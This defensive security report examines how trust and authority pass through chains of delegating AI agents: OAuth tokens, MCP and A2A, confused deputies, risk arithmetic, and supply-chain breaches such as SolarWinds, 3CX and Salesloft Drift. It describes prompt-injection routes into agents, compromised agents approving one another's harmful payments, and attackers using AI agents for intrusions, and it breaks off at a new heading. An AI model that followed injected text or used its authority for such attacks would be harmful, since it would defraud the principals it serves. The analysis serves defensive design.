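# Transitive trust failures in chains of delegating AI agents

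## How AI agents delegate and what each link trusts

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It plans a step, acts through software tools, reads the outcome and plans again. Agents can hand parts of their work to other agents. A delegation chain is the sequence from the principal, through one or more agents, to the tool or service that finally acts. Each handover in the chain is called a hop.

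Chains of delegating AI agents bring back an old security problem, transitive trust. If A trusts B, and B trusts C, then A comes to depend on C, often without having heard of C. Theorists dispute whether A has any reason to trust C in such a case, but A is exposed to harm from C either way.

Companies faced this problem long before AI agents. In a supply chain compromise, an attacker reaches victims through a supplier, component or service they rely on. In business email compromise (BEC), a fraudster hijacks or imitates a business correspondent to redirect money or data. In both cases, the harmful file or message seems to come from a party the victim already deals with. Seeing which of these failures recur among agents, and which change, requires knowing what one agent passes to the next.

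### How an orchestrator divides a task

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls the software around the model a "harness". The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. It may also include checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. The distinction matters for security because a harness is ordinary software and can block an action whatever the model writes.

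The agent that divides a task is the orchestrator, and an agent that receives part of it is a sub-agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its research feature this way. In a description that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, one agent plans the research and then creates other agents that search in parallel.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a new sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent gives it one string of text, which must include any file path or earlier decision the sub-agent needs. The sub-agent may read dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the parent, which may summarise that message before a person sees it. The sub-agent does, however, get every tool available to sub-agents unless the developer lists the ones it may use. It can also create sub-agents of its own, so one request can grow into a tree unless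 the developer caps the depth.

By default, then, each handoff loses context, but a sub-agent can still have as much power to act as the agent that delegated to it. Anthropic presents the lost context as a benefit, and it does reduce cost and help agents focus. But a sub-agent then cannot compare its brief with the principal's request, and an orchestrator that has only a short summary cannot see which document a figure came from.

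Agents in a chain pass instructions and credentials down and results back up. Results are text, so they can also contain instructions. Recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scan a sub-agent's final message for passages that imitate system markers and neutralize them before the parent reads the message. The scan never removes or rewords what the sub-agent wrote, so a wrong bank account number in an ordinary sentence would reach the parent unchanged.

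It is less clear how many organisations run long chains. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Coding tools were the main exception. In some customer-service systems, a routing agent passes a query to a specialist agent, usually with the whole original context, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. The consultations covered only some firms, and the market changes quickly.

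### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

An agent needs permission to act in someone's account. The older way to give a program that permission was to share the account password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists problems with this: the program gains far more access than it needs, the owner cannot revoke one program's access without revoking every program's, and a break-in at any of the programs exposes everything the password protects.

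OAuth replaces the password with a narrower permission. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. Her approval is an OAuth grant, which lets one application act in a user's account at another without the password. The printing service exchanges the grant for an access token, a string that represents a specific lifetime and scope (the set of actions and resources that a credential permits).

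Access tokens are often bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A service that receives one can check that it is genuine, unexpired and covers the request, but the service cannot tell from the token alone whether the holder is the application that the user approved.

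The natural safeguard for a chain of agents is attenuation, which means narrowing the scope of authority at each hop. Hardt's OAuth standard allows access tokens that permit less than the underlying grant, so a careful developer can obtain a separate, weaker token for each sub-agent. But the standard doesn't stop an agent from passing on the token it already has. According to an article published by O'Reilly, each hop either reuses the original token, which permits too much, or carries no token, which leaves the delegation untracked. The writer is developing his own token format to fill this gap, so he has some interest in making the gap look large. Still, a developer has to do extra work to avoid the problem he describes.

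Revoking a credential or permission means withdrawing it before it expires. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* that how fast this takes effect depends on the token's design. Some services check a token with its issuer every time someone presents it, so a revoked token stops working at its next use. Other tokens carry their own authorisation data, so the service doesn't check with the issuer. Such a token can keep working until it expires unless the operator adds a way for the issuer to notify the service, so some issuers keep token lifetimes short.

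The issuer's policy also determines whether revoking one token revokes the other tokens issued under the same grant. In a chain, an administrator could therefore revoke an orchestrator's token and leave a sub-agent's token valid. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), still a draft in February 2026, proposes a way for a security tool to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens with a single request.

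### Text that an agent takes for an order

An attacker doesn't need to steal an agent's access token if they can get the agent to act for them. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a website visitor's input as a command. Programmers can permanently fix that vulnerability because databases process commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, so it has no built-in way to separate what its operator wrote from what a stranger wrote.

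David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV, which a screening model then follows as if the recruiter had written it. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate this flaw. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. He also advises limiting the model's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

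Delegation lets an attacker target an agent with valuable permissions indirectly, by getting injected text to another agent whose output the privileged agent accepts.

### Two protocols for connecting agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers the tool, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. MCP's *Authorization* specification (July 2026 edition) makes authorisation optional. Servers that implement it over the web must reject any token that was not issued for them, and must not pass such tokens on. Under this rule, a payment system's server must reject a token issued for an email tool.

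Under the specification, clients should also request only the scopes they need. When a later operation needs more, the client should request a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the extra ones. A client that performs many operations can therefore end up with much more authority than its current step requires. In addition, the server cannot determine from a valid token whether the request stems from anything the principal wanted.

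Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents discover one another and exchange tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), MCP covers an agent's use of a tool, while A2A covers one agent's delegation to another. An agent publishes a card, a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A client agent sends a message, follows the resulting task through its stages and collects the output.

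A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client sees the agent's card and the task's progress, but not the agent's tools, memory or model. If the remote agent delegates in turn, the client may never learn of it.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts the A2A project, reports in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that its use in enterprises is growing. This is compatible with what Reid and colleagues heard from firms, since a company can support a protocol well before it lets its agents delegate work to parties it doesn't know.

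### A chain that pays invoices

Suppose a finance manager asks an assistant agent to pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000. The assistant, as the orchestrator, uses an invoice-reading agent to extract the details, a payment agent to send the money, and an email tool that other staff and agents share. It also receives messages from a supplier's agent. The manager has approved an OAuth grant on the company's bank account, and the assistant passes the resulting bearer token to the payment agent.

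In a plain version of this system, with no safeguards beyond those just described, every link contains something that the receiver accepts unchecked.

| Link | What passes | What the receiver accepts unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to assistant | The request and the grant | That the person logged in is the manager |
| Assistant to invoice-reading agent | A written brief | That the brief matches the manager's request |
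| Invoice to invoice-reading agent | A document from outside | That the supplier wrote it, and that it contains no instructions to the agent |
| Invoice-reading agent to assistant | Payee, amount and account number | That these match the invoice, and that the account is the supplier's |
| Email tool to assistant | Messages from a shared mailbox | That the named sender wrote them |
| Supplier's agent to assistant | Messages about invoices and bank details | That the supplier stands behind them |
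| Assistant to payment agent | A payment order and the bearer token | That the manager's approval covers this payment |
| Payment agent to bank | The order and the same token | That the holder is the party the manager approved |

The link to the supplier's agent can be stronger than the table suggests. A2A lets an organisation sign its agent's card, and a client that verifies the signature can detect any later change to the card. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare stresses that the client must still decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key. The signature also does not cover what the agent later sends. Ghumare also describes a risk that arises when a remote agent pauses to request a credential. The request can pass up the chain from agent to agent, and if the credential returns by the same route, every agent in between can read it.

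The $10,000 limit begins as a phrase in the manager's request. Jones and Hardt's standard lets whoever issues the tokens define their scopes, so the bank decides whether a token can specify a maximum amount. If the bank offers only a general permission to make payments, the limit exists only as text that language models are supposed to follow. If the bank does enforce a limit, it would restrict the size of each payment but not who receives it. Twenty invoices of $9,800 with a false account number would all pass, moving $196,000 in total.

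A better design gives the token to the payment agent alone. The O'Reilly article recommends this for a similar chain of payer, bookkeeper and banking agent, where only the banking agent needs authority over the bank account. An attacker who took over the assistant could not steal the token from it, but could still order payments, because the payment agent acts on the assistant's instructions. David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The invoice-reading agent can easily follow this rule because it does not need to pay anyone, but the assistant breaks it every time it reads a supplier's message and then orders a payment.

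### Five questions for any incident

Suppose a fraudster puts a false account number into an invoice. The invoice-reading agent copies it correctly, the assistant orders the payment, the payment agent presents a valid token, and the bank pays. No software has malfunctioned and nobody has stolen a credential. The same five questions apply to this case, to a breach at a software supplier, and to an email fraud that involves no AI.

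1. What did the receiver accept? The assistant accepted an account number as the supplier's.
2. What did the receiver check? The assistant checked nothing about the account. Further down, the bank checked the token and its scope, which were both in order.
3. Whose authority did the harmful action use? It used the finance manager's, through the grant on the bank account.
4. How many hops lay between entry and harm? Three: from the invoice-reading agent to the assistant, from there to the payment agent, and from there to the bank.
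5. How did someone detect the abuse and revoke the access behind it? Here the first warning might be the real supplier's complaint about an unpaid bill. Revoking the token would stop further payments, but it would not bring back the money or correct the account number in the company's records.

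## Theory of when trust carries along a chain

The finance manager in the invoice example chose the assistant, but may never have heard of the invoice-reading agent and almost certainly did not choose the software that agent uses to read scanned pages. Computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed about whether the manager trusts that software, partly because they use the word "trust" for different things.

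### The case against transitive trust

One argument that trust isn't transitive came out of work on public-key cryptography. In a public-key system, each party publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret, so anyone can check who signed a message. In principle, this lets people decide for themselves whom to trust. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) objected to theories of trust that take this choice away. If trust passes automatically from A through B to C, B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

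*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) developed the argument with an everyday case. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol, who has always serviced his car well. But Carol does good work for Bob because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was honest and was right to trust Carol with his own car, but his experience didn't apply to Alice.

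Christianson treats trust as a substitute for knowledge. Alice trusts Bob when she acts as if he will respect her interests, although he could still damage them. If she were certain of him, she would have no need to trust him. In an example Christianson borrows from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, Alice may feel safe in a room with a psychopath shackled to the wall, but she doesn't trust him. Every trust assumption therefore brings some risk, so a good design requires few of them. Christianson calls limiting these assumptions "trust confinement". Confinement would be hopeless if trust were automatically transitive, because Bob could decide to trust Rob, whom Alice believes to be an attacker, and Alice would then be trusting Rob too.

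Chains of trust also form between certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for which key belongs to whom. In a simple tree, one authority sits above two others, each with its own clients. Edwina, a client of the left-hand authority, wants the key of George, a client of the right-hand one. Her authority doesn't have George's key, so it asks the top authority, which in turn has to rely on the right-hand one. Edwina has to assume that trust carries up the tree and back down. Once clients on every branch do the same, all the authorities have to trust one another, and each client has to trust the entire tree. Herald, Clarke and Christianson, in *A Non-Transitive Trust Model for Key Distribution*, find the same hidden assumption in PGP, an encryption system whose users vouch for each other's keys.

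Christianson accepts that reliance is transitive. Suppose Alice needs a security certificate that only Bob may issue, and Bob has Carol run the tests. Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. But she doesn't have to trust Carol, because the tests are public and, with enough skill, Alice can rerun them to see whether Bob did his job. The finance manager could likewise check the account number on each payment order against the company's own supplier records.

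The formal part of the paper examines a failed proof that trust is transitive. Christianson treats trust as a rule of inference, so if Alice trusts Bob and believes that he said something, she believes it too. Suppose that Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol tells Alice something. Alice might reason that Bob would believe Carol if he heard this, and that what Bob believes is generally right, so she should believe it as well. This argument doesn't depend on Bob's honesty, so it would work just as well if he were a liar. The mistake is to assume that Bob would take Carol's words to mean what Alice takes them to mean.

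In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds the backup key to Bob's online presence and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key so that Bob can still get in, or destroy it to keep others out. Bob's security policy determines which she does, and Alice doesn't know that policy. Carol gives Alice a string of characters and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now falsely believes that the string is Bob's key, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done exactly what Bob trusts her to do.

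Private understandings like this could arise in a chain of agents. An A2A client has no access to a remote agent's internals, so it may receive "task completed" without the instructions the remote agent gave its own sub-agent about what counts as completion.

### The case for it

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, takes the opposite position in a lecture slide titled *Transitive Trust*. If A trusts B and B trusts C, he writes, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. His modern example is single sign-on, in which one login opens many services. A company that accepts logins from an outside identity provider is open to anyone the provider wrongly lets in.

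Christianson could accept Bellovin's account as a description, but wants designers to prevent what Bellovin treats as the normal condition of networks. Christianson also mentions a definition of trust that fits Bellovin's usage. Under this definition, from the security engineer Ross Anderson, Alice trusts Bob if Bob has the power to violate her security policy, so people can trust someone they have never heard of.

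In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano argues that trust is transitive when it works as it should. He accepts that reliance is transitive in fact, since a passenger who relies on a pilot also relies on the ground crew, and that trust is not, because people often trust someone who trusts a person they distrust. But he argues that something has gone wrong when they do. A client who learns that a contractor has passed part of the job to someone the client distrusts will probably stop trusting the contractor, at least for that job.

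That standard is very demanding, and Alfano's later paper *The Topology of Communities of Trust* weakens it. In that paper, B's trust in C gives A a reason to trust C, but other considerations can outweigh it. Alfano also sets conditions for trusting C through B. B must trust C with the same task that A trusts B with, and A must trust B's judgement of who is trustworthy for that task. The garage recommendation fails the first condition, because Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, not to service her car. But meeting that condition wouldn't have protected her. Even if Bob were a mechanic whom Alice trusted with her car, Carol would still have had a reason to treat him better than Alice. This supports Alfano's weaker claim that other evidence can override an intermediary's trust. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi also warn against deriving the transitivity of trust from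 mathematical transitivity.

Alfano's reasons for believing an intermediary are about people. Someone good at a job tends to be good at judging others who do it, and someone who means well is unlikely to recommend a person they expect to cheat. A person can also vouch for another, which means accepting responsibility if the other fails. These reasons apply only weakly to agents. An orchestrator may use a sub-agent because a developer configured it that way, or because the sub-agent's card lists a suitable skill, and neither is much evidence that the sub-agent is reliable. An orchestrator also can't take responsibility if the sub-agent fails, so the company that runs the orchestrator would have to.

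### Exposure and justified trust

Separating exposure from justified trust resolves much of the disagreement. Exposure is the harm C can do to A, whether or not A knows of C or has reason to trust it. Bellovin describes exposure, Christianson denies that A's exposure to C gives A any reason to trust C, and Alfano describes when A might have such a reason, so all three can be right.

Exposure isn't automatically transitive either. Christianson points out in a footnote that even if Bob can break Alice's security policy and Carol can break Bob's, Carol may not be able to break Alice's. That depends on what Carol can make Bob do. Suppose the supplier's agent in the invoice example uses an online calendar. A fraudster who controls the calendar can make the supplier miss meetings, but can't redirect the manager's payments unless text in a calendar entry can lead the supplier's agent to send out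 new bank details.

With ordinary software, a programmer can often rule that out, because the code that reads meeting times never touches bank details. This is harder with a language model, because any text the model reads may affect anything it writes next. Exposure in agents is therefore closer to Bellovin's rule than exposure in conventional programs, and a tool that seems unrelated to payments may still affect them.

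The two questions also depend on each other. Alfano writes that he wouldn't lend his car to someone likely to lend it to a person he distrusts. By the same reasoning, A can't fully judge B without knowing whom B depends on. Yet Christianson expects B to keep that private, for commercial reasons among others. A company that can't get this information has to limit what B can do or check B's results.

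### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In Christianson's and Alfano's examples, someone misjudges a person or lacks information about them. Authority can also be misused when the program in the middle does exactly what its programmers intended. Norm Hardy, a software architect, named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

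Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, the compiler also wrote to a file in its own system directory. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Those records were then lost in four steps.

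1. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for that directory and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, which Tymshare lost.

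Hardy finds a fault in each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to any file with the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever staff added one. The code that wrote the output was correct until staff granted the licence, and to discover the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

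The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program select either one. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the same problem arose with permissions unrelated to files.

### Why capabilities help where access lists do not

An access list records who may use a file. When a program names the file, the operating system checks whether that program has permission. Security researchers call this kind of power ambient authority, because the program always has it and exercises it just by naming things. At Tymshare, the system correctly found that the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but it never checked whether the customer did.

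If every write required both the compiler and the customer running it to have permission, the compiler could no longer record its statistics, because ordinary customers must not be able to write to the statistics file.

Hardy's solution uses capabilities. A capability is a reference that a program can't forge, and that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler another, for the output file. The compiler uses each capability for its intended purpose and never handles a file name. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, so the attack fails without the compiler having to check whether the request is allowed. Hardy says that his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems because capabilities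 replaced several other mechanisms. His employer, Key Logic, had built such a system, so he had an interest in that claim.

A sub-agent that gets every available tool by default has ambient authority. So does a payment agent whose bearer token covers any payment from the company's account. The account number on a false invoice can then misdirect the agent's authority, as the file name did at Tymshare. In a capability design, the payment agent would hold a separate permission for each approved supplier account. If a fraudster put an unapproved account number on an invoice, the agent would have no permission to pay it. Several groups have since built tokens for agents based on related principles.

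This defence is also weaker for agents than for Hardy's compiler. The compiler's code kept statistics and debugging output apart, and lacked only a way to express the difference to the operating system. A language model reads the manager's request and the supplier's message as one stretch of text, so an agent that holds permissions from both parties may still use one party's permission for the other's purposes. For instance, it might pay a genuine supplier twice because of a forged payment reminder. Capabilities limit the damage a confused agent can do without making it harder to confuse.

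### Authorization propagation

Authorization can also fail in a chain that nobody attacks. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) defines authorization propagation as the task of keeping access rules intact while agents fetch data, delegate work and combine results. Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, argues that this task would remain even if prompt injection were completely solved.

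The paper represents a workflow as a graph. Each point is an action, such as retrieving a document or combining two results, and each arrow shows data passing from one action to the next. A conventional access system decides whether one subject may use one resource at one time. Tallam claims that each of these decisions can be correct while the workflow as a whole breaks the rules.

In Tallam's main example, an analyst studying a company before a deal asks for a summary of liabilities that could change its valuation. An orchestrator splits the request into searches of financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memos. A retrieval agent has access to the deal's document room but not to the committee's restricted workspace, which contains a memo about a possible liability. Another agent combines the results. Tallam finds three sub-problems in such chains.

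Transitive delegation concerns how much authority each agent should have. If every agent inherits all of the analyst's authority, the retrieval agent can read files unrelated to its search. If each agent has only its own identity, the agents may be unable to finish the work. Tallam wants authority that never grows along the chain and that someone can revoke at any point. Each access should require the analyst's permission, but that permission alone should not be enough. Hardy's capabilities fit these aims fairly well, because an agent can pass on only what it holds.

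Capabilities don't help with aggregation inference, in which an agent combines sources it has permission to use and the result reveals restricted information. Tallam cites work by Tianshi Li in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people through searches that each looked harmless. The problem is familiar from statistical databases and classified information. Agents make it harder because they may find new sources as they work, and nobody can specify in advance what a language model will infer from them. Tallam doesn't claim a general solution. Leaving material out also causes problems, because a summary without the restricted memo may comply with every access rule and still mislead the analyst if the agent presents it as complete.

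Temporal validity is the problem of permissions that change while the agents are working. Checking permissions only at the start is simple, but the agents may keep reading data after someone restricts it. Checking at every access prevents this but can leave a workflow half finished. Checking just before delivery keeps a forbidden summary from the analyst, but only after the agents have read the documents.

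The choice matters more when agents work quickly. Suppose an agent makes five calls a second, using a token that services accept for ten minutes without contacting the issuer. If an administrator withdraws the agent's permission just after it receives the token, the agent can still make about 3,000 calls. A token that expires after 50 uses would limit it to 50 calls at any speed. Tallam takes the case for counting uses from a paper by Vladyslav Parakhin and concludes that systems should check at each access.

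Tallam also reports three failures that engineers found and fixed on one commercial AI platform. In the first, the software failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and fell back to a wider login, which let the user reach resources outside that workspace. In the second, the platform reported that it had set up a workspace session when it had not. In the third, the platform lacked proof that add-on components came from a verified build. No attacker was involved, which supports Tallam's main point. The failures are weaker evidence about chains of agents, because the first two concern a user's session in a workspace, with no agent delegating to another, and Tallam describes no harm from the third. Tallam also concedes that three cases from one system do not prove the model.

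### Three calculations

None of these theories gives a figure for how much risk a longer chain adds. Simple arithmetic can, if its assumptions are clear.

Suppose each link in a chain has the same chance, *p*, of being compromised in a given year. If the links fail independently, the chance of at least one compromise in a chain of *n* links is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 2%, that chance is 7.8% for four links and 33% for twenty. Treating this as the chance of harm assumes that any one compromise is enough to cause it.

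Bellovin's slide equates the security of a trust graph with that of its weakest link. This is a reasonable guide to how much effort a determined attacker needs, but it understates how often something will go wrong. In the four-link chain, no single link has a risk above 2%, but the whole chain has a risk of almost 8%.

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. To find A's belief in C, his standard discounting rule multiplies A's belief in B as an adviser by B's belief in C. Three links at 0.9 give a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and seven links give less than 0.5. If the remaining 0.1 at each link is disbelief, the final opinion after three links has 0.08 disbelief and 0.19 uncertainty. Most of the lost belief becomes uncertainty because A learns little from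 an adviser it distrusts and has no reason to conclude the opposite of what the adviser recommends.

This calculation assumes that every opinion concerns the same task and that a recommendation is as good for A as it was for B. The garage example breaks the second assumption. If Carol's work for Bob shows nothing about how she will treat Alice, multiplying their scores won't help Alice decide whether to trust Carol. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, which itself builds on subjective logic, calls all the earlier mathematical operators for transitive trust ad hoc and says any simple model can be expected to have "rather poor predictive power". It proposes treating a recommendation as evidence to weigh when judging the third party. The 0.73 therefore illustrates that second-hand trust should be weaker than first-hand trust, but it is not the probability that an agent is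 safe.

Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* that if each compromised agent feeds *d* others, an attack can reach up to *d*ʰ agents at hop *h*. If *d* is 3, the attack can reach 3 agents at the first hop, 9 at the second and 27 at the third, a total of 39 besides the one where it began. This worst case assumes that every handover passes on the compromise, no two agents feed the same one, and nobody intervenes.

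If only half the handovers succeed, the expected total falls from 39 to about 7. If fewer than a third succeed, each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, and the attack tends to die out. Sharma and colleagues compare this threshold with the reproduction number of a disease. They also point out that an agent that summarises its input may dilute a malicious instruction or reword it so that a later filter misses it. Only experiments can show how often each happens.

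### How a shared tool changes the results

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. In the invoice example, several agents use the same email tool. Suppose that four agents each have a 2% yearly chance of compromise, all of it from one shared tool, and that whoever controls the tool controls every agent that uses it.

| Event within a year | Independent risks | All risk from one shared tool |
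|---|---|---|
| At least one of the four agents compromised | 7.8% | 2% |
| A payment agent and the agent that checks it both compromised | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50 |
| All four agents compromised | About 1 in 6 million | 1 in 50 |

Sharing the tool makes an incident less likely but much more serious. The second row matters most to a company that uses a checking agent as a safeguard. If both agents depend on the same tool, the checker adds no protection against an attacker who controls that tool, even though it nominally makes an undetected bad payment fifty times less likely. Sharma and colleagues describe the same failure, in which one compromised agent proposes a harmful action and another approves it.

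Real systems fall between the two columns. If each of the four agents has a 2% risk of its own and the shared tool adds another 2%, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 9.6%, and the chance that all four are compromised is still about 1 in 50.

A shared tool also distorts the other two calculations. Two agents that recommend the same supplier after reading the same forged email provide only one piece of evidence, however high their separate trust scores. If all 39 agents in the branching example use the compromised tool, the attack can reach each of them in a single hop, so limiting the depth of delegation would not contain it.

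## Incident reports on suppliers and stored credentials

Published investigations of five supply chain compromises, from SolarWinds in 2020 to ConnectWise in October 2026, show how exposure passes along a chain.

The attackers exploited trust in code and trust in credentials. A company trusts code when it runs a program because of who published it. It trusts a credential when it carries out a request because the sender holds a valid token, key or password. Agents depend on both kinds of trust, since they install software and carry tokens. The difference matters most after an attack. A tampered program can do anything its machine allows, so a company that has run one has to work out what the program did. A stolen credential works only within its scope, and its issuer can revoke it.

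### Updates with valid signatures

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russian hackers broke into the server on which SolarWinds built Orion and hid a backdoor in the program. This method was new at the time, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the tampered program with its own digital certificate and sent it out as a routine update.

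A signature reveals only changes made to a file after it was signed. The intruders altered this update before it was signed, so customers who checked the signature found it valid and had no warning of the tampering. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the update. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies whose networks the intruders went on to explore.

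That attack took one hop, from SolarWinds to its customers, while the attack on 3CX, which makes software for phone and video calls, took two. By November 2021, North Korean hackers had broken into Trading Technologies and put a backdoor in X_Trader, its futures trading program. They signed the tampered version with the company's certificate, and it stayed on the company's website for months. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed it on a personal computer. The backdoor gave the hackers full control of that computer, and they stole the employee's work credentials from it.

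Two days later the hackers entered 3CX's network, according to SecurityWeek's *Cascading Supply Chain Attack*. They reached the servers where 3CX built and signed its Windows and macOS programs, and 3CX's customers began downloading tampered versions in March 2023. The hackers then chose which of those customers to pursue further. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists targets in defence and cryptocurrency. It calls this the first publicly reported case of one supply chain compromise triggering another.

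Trading Technologies objected to that description. A spokesperson told Zero Day that the company had never supplied 3CX and had no relationship with it. X_Trader was a niche product for banks and their clients, and the company had retired it in April 2020 after 18 months of notices to customers. The spokesperson could think of no reason for anyone at 3CX to download it. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach, doesn't know the reason either.

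The objection is correct about business relationships. 3CX had not chosen Trading Technologies and had no contract with it, so no review of 3CX's suppliers would have included it. But 3CX was exposed to Trading Technologies through one employee's computer, which is transitive trust as Bellovin describes it. The case also shows that a program's popularity is a poor measure of exposure. Trading Technologies eventually confirmed that only 97 people had downloaded the tampered program, but one of them worked for 3CX, which had more than 600,000 customers.

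### Tokens that a supplier keeps for its customers

Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential buyers. Many companies used OAuth grants to connect Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records, and Drift kept the resulting tokens. The thief in the Salesloft Drift case therefore didn't need to tamper with any software that Drift's customers ran.

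*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone used those tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Larsen, Lin and colleagues, who investigated the theft for Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, judged that the thief mainly wanted more credentials. The thief then searched the stolen data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Companies' records often contain such credentials, for example because a customer has typed a password into a support request.

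One theft at Salesloft gave the thief access to all these accounts. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said the thief used a single stolen token to reach the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Salesloft later reported that the intruder had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

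A conventional program holding the same tokens as Drift would have exposed the same data, since the thief didn't have to mislead the chatbot. Drift's role as an AI agent still matters because an agent is more useful to a business the more accounts it can reach, so companies that sell agents tend to collect their customers' tokens.

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for small and mid-sized companies. Its access to their clients' data was more powerful than a collection of separate tokens. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Zorz, 2026) explains how that access works. A provider may look after dozens or hundreds of client organisations, and uses ConnectWise's Cloud Backup to copy their email, files and chats. An administrator at each client approves broad permissions for the backup application,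 which can then read and write data in the client's tenant (its separate area of Microsoft 365) without anyone signing in.

A single credential, stored on ConnectWise's side, worked in every tenant that had approved the application. A client could neither have leaked nor protected it. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) points out that because the credential belonged to an application, Microsoft's systems never required a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

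Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October 2026, an attacker used the compromised ConnectWise credential to sign in as the backup application to one tenant after another. The sign-ins were a few seconds apart and in a fixed order, which suggests a script. Huntress, a security company that monitors many small businesses, had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 173 tenants by 17 October, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026). The sign-ins came from a commercial hosting company's address, whereas the real backup service connects from inside Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's identity system issued tokens to the attacker anyway.

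Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the same attacker, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, had just spent four days guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 failed attempts, or about 460 per account, and the organisations' own defences kept it out of every account. The next day, the stolen credential let the group bypass the equivalent defences at every organisation that used the backup application.

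Storm-0940 used AI agents in both campaigns. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) identifies the tool as ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models carry out intrusions with little human help. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says its data are consistent with this but describes the activity as scripted tooling that a person steered. In either case, AI sped up the attack but did not change the trust it exploited. The clients had trusted a backup program, and a human thief with the same credential could have read the same mailboxes.

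### A worm that alternates between code and credentials

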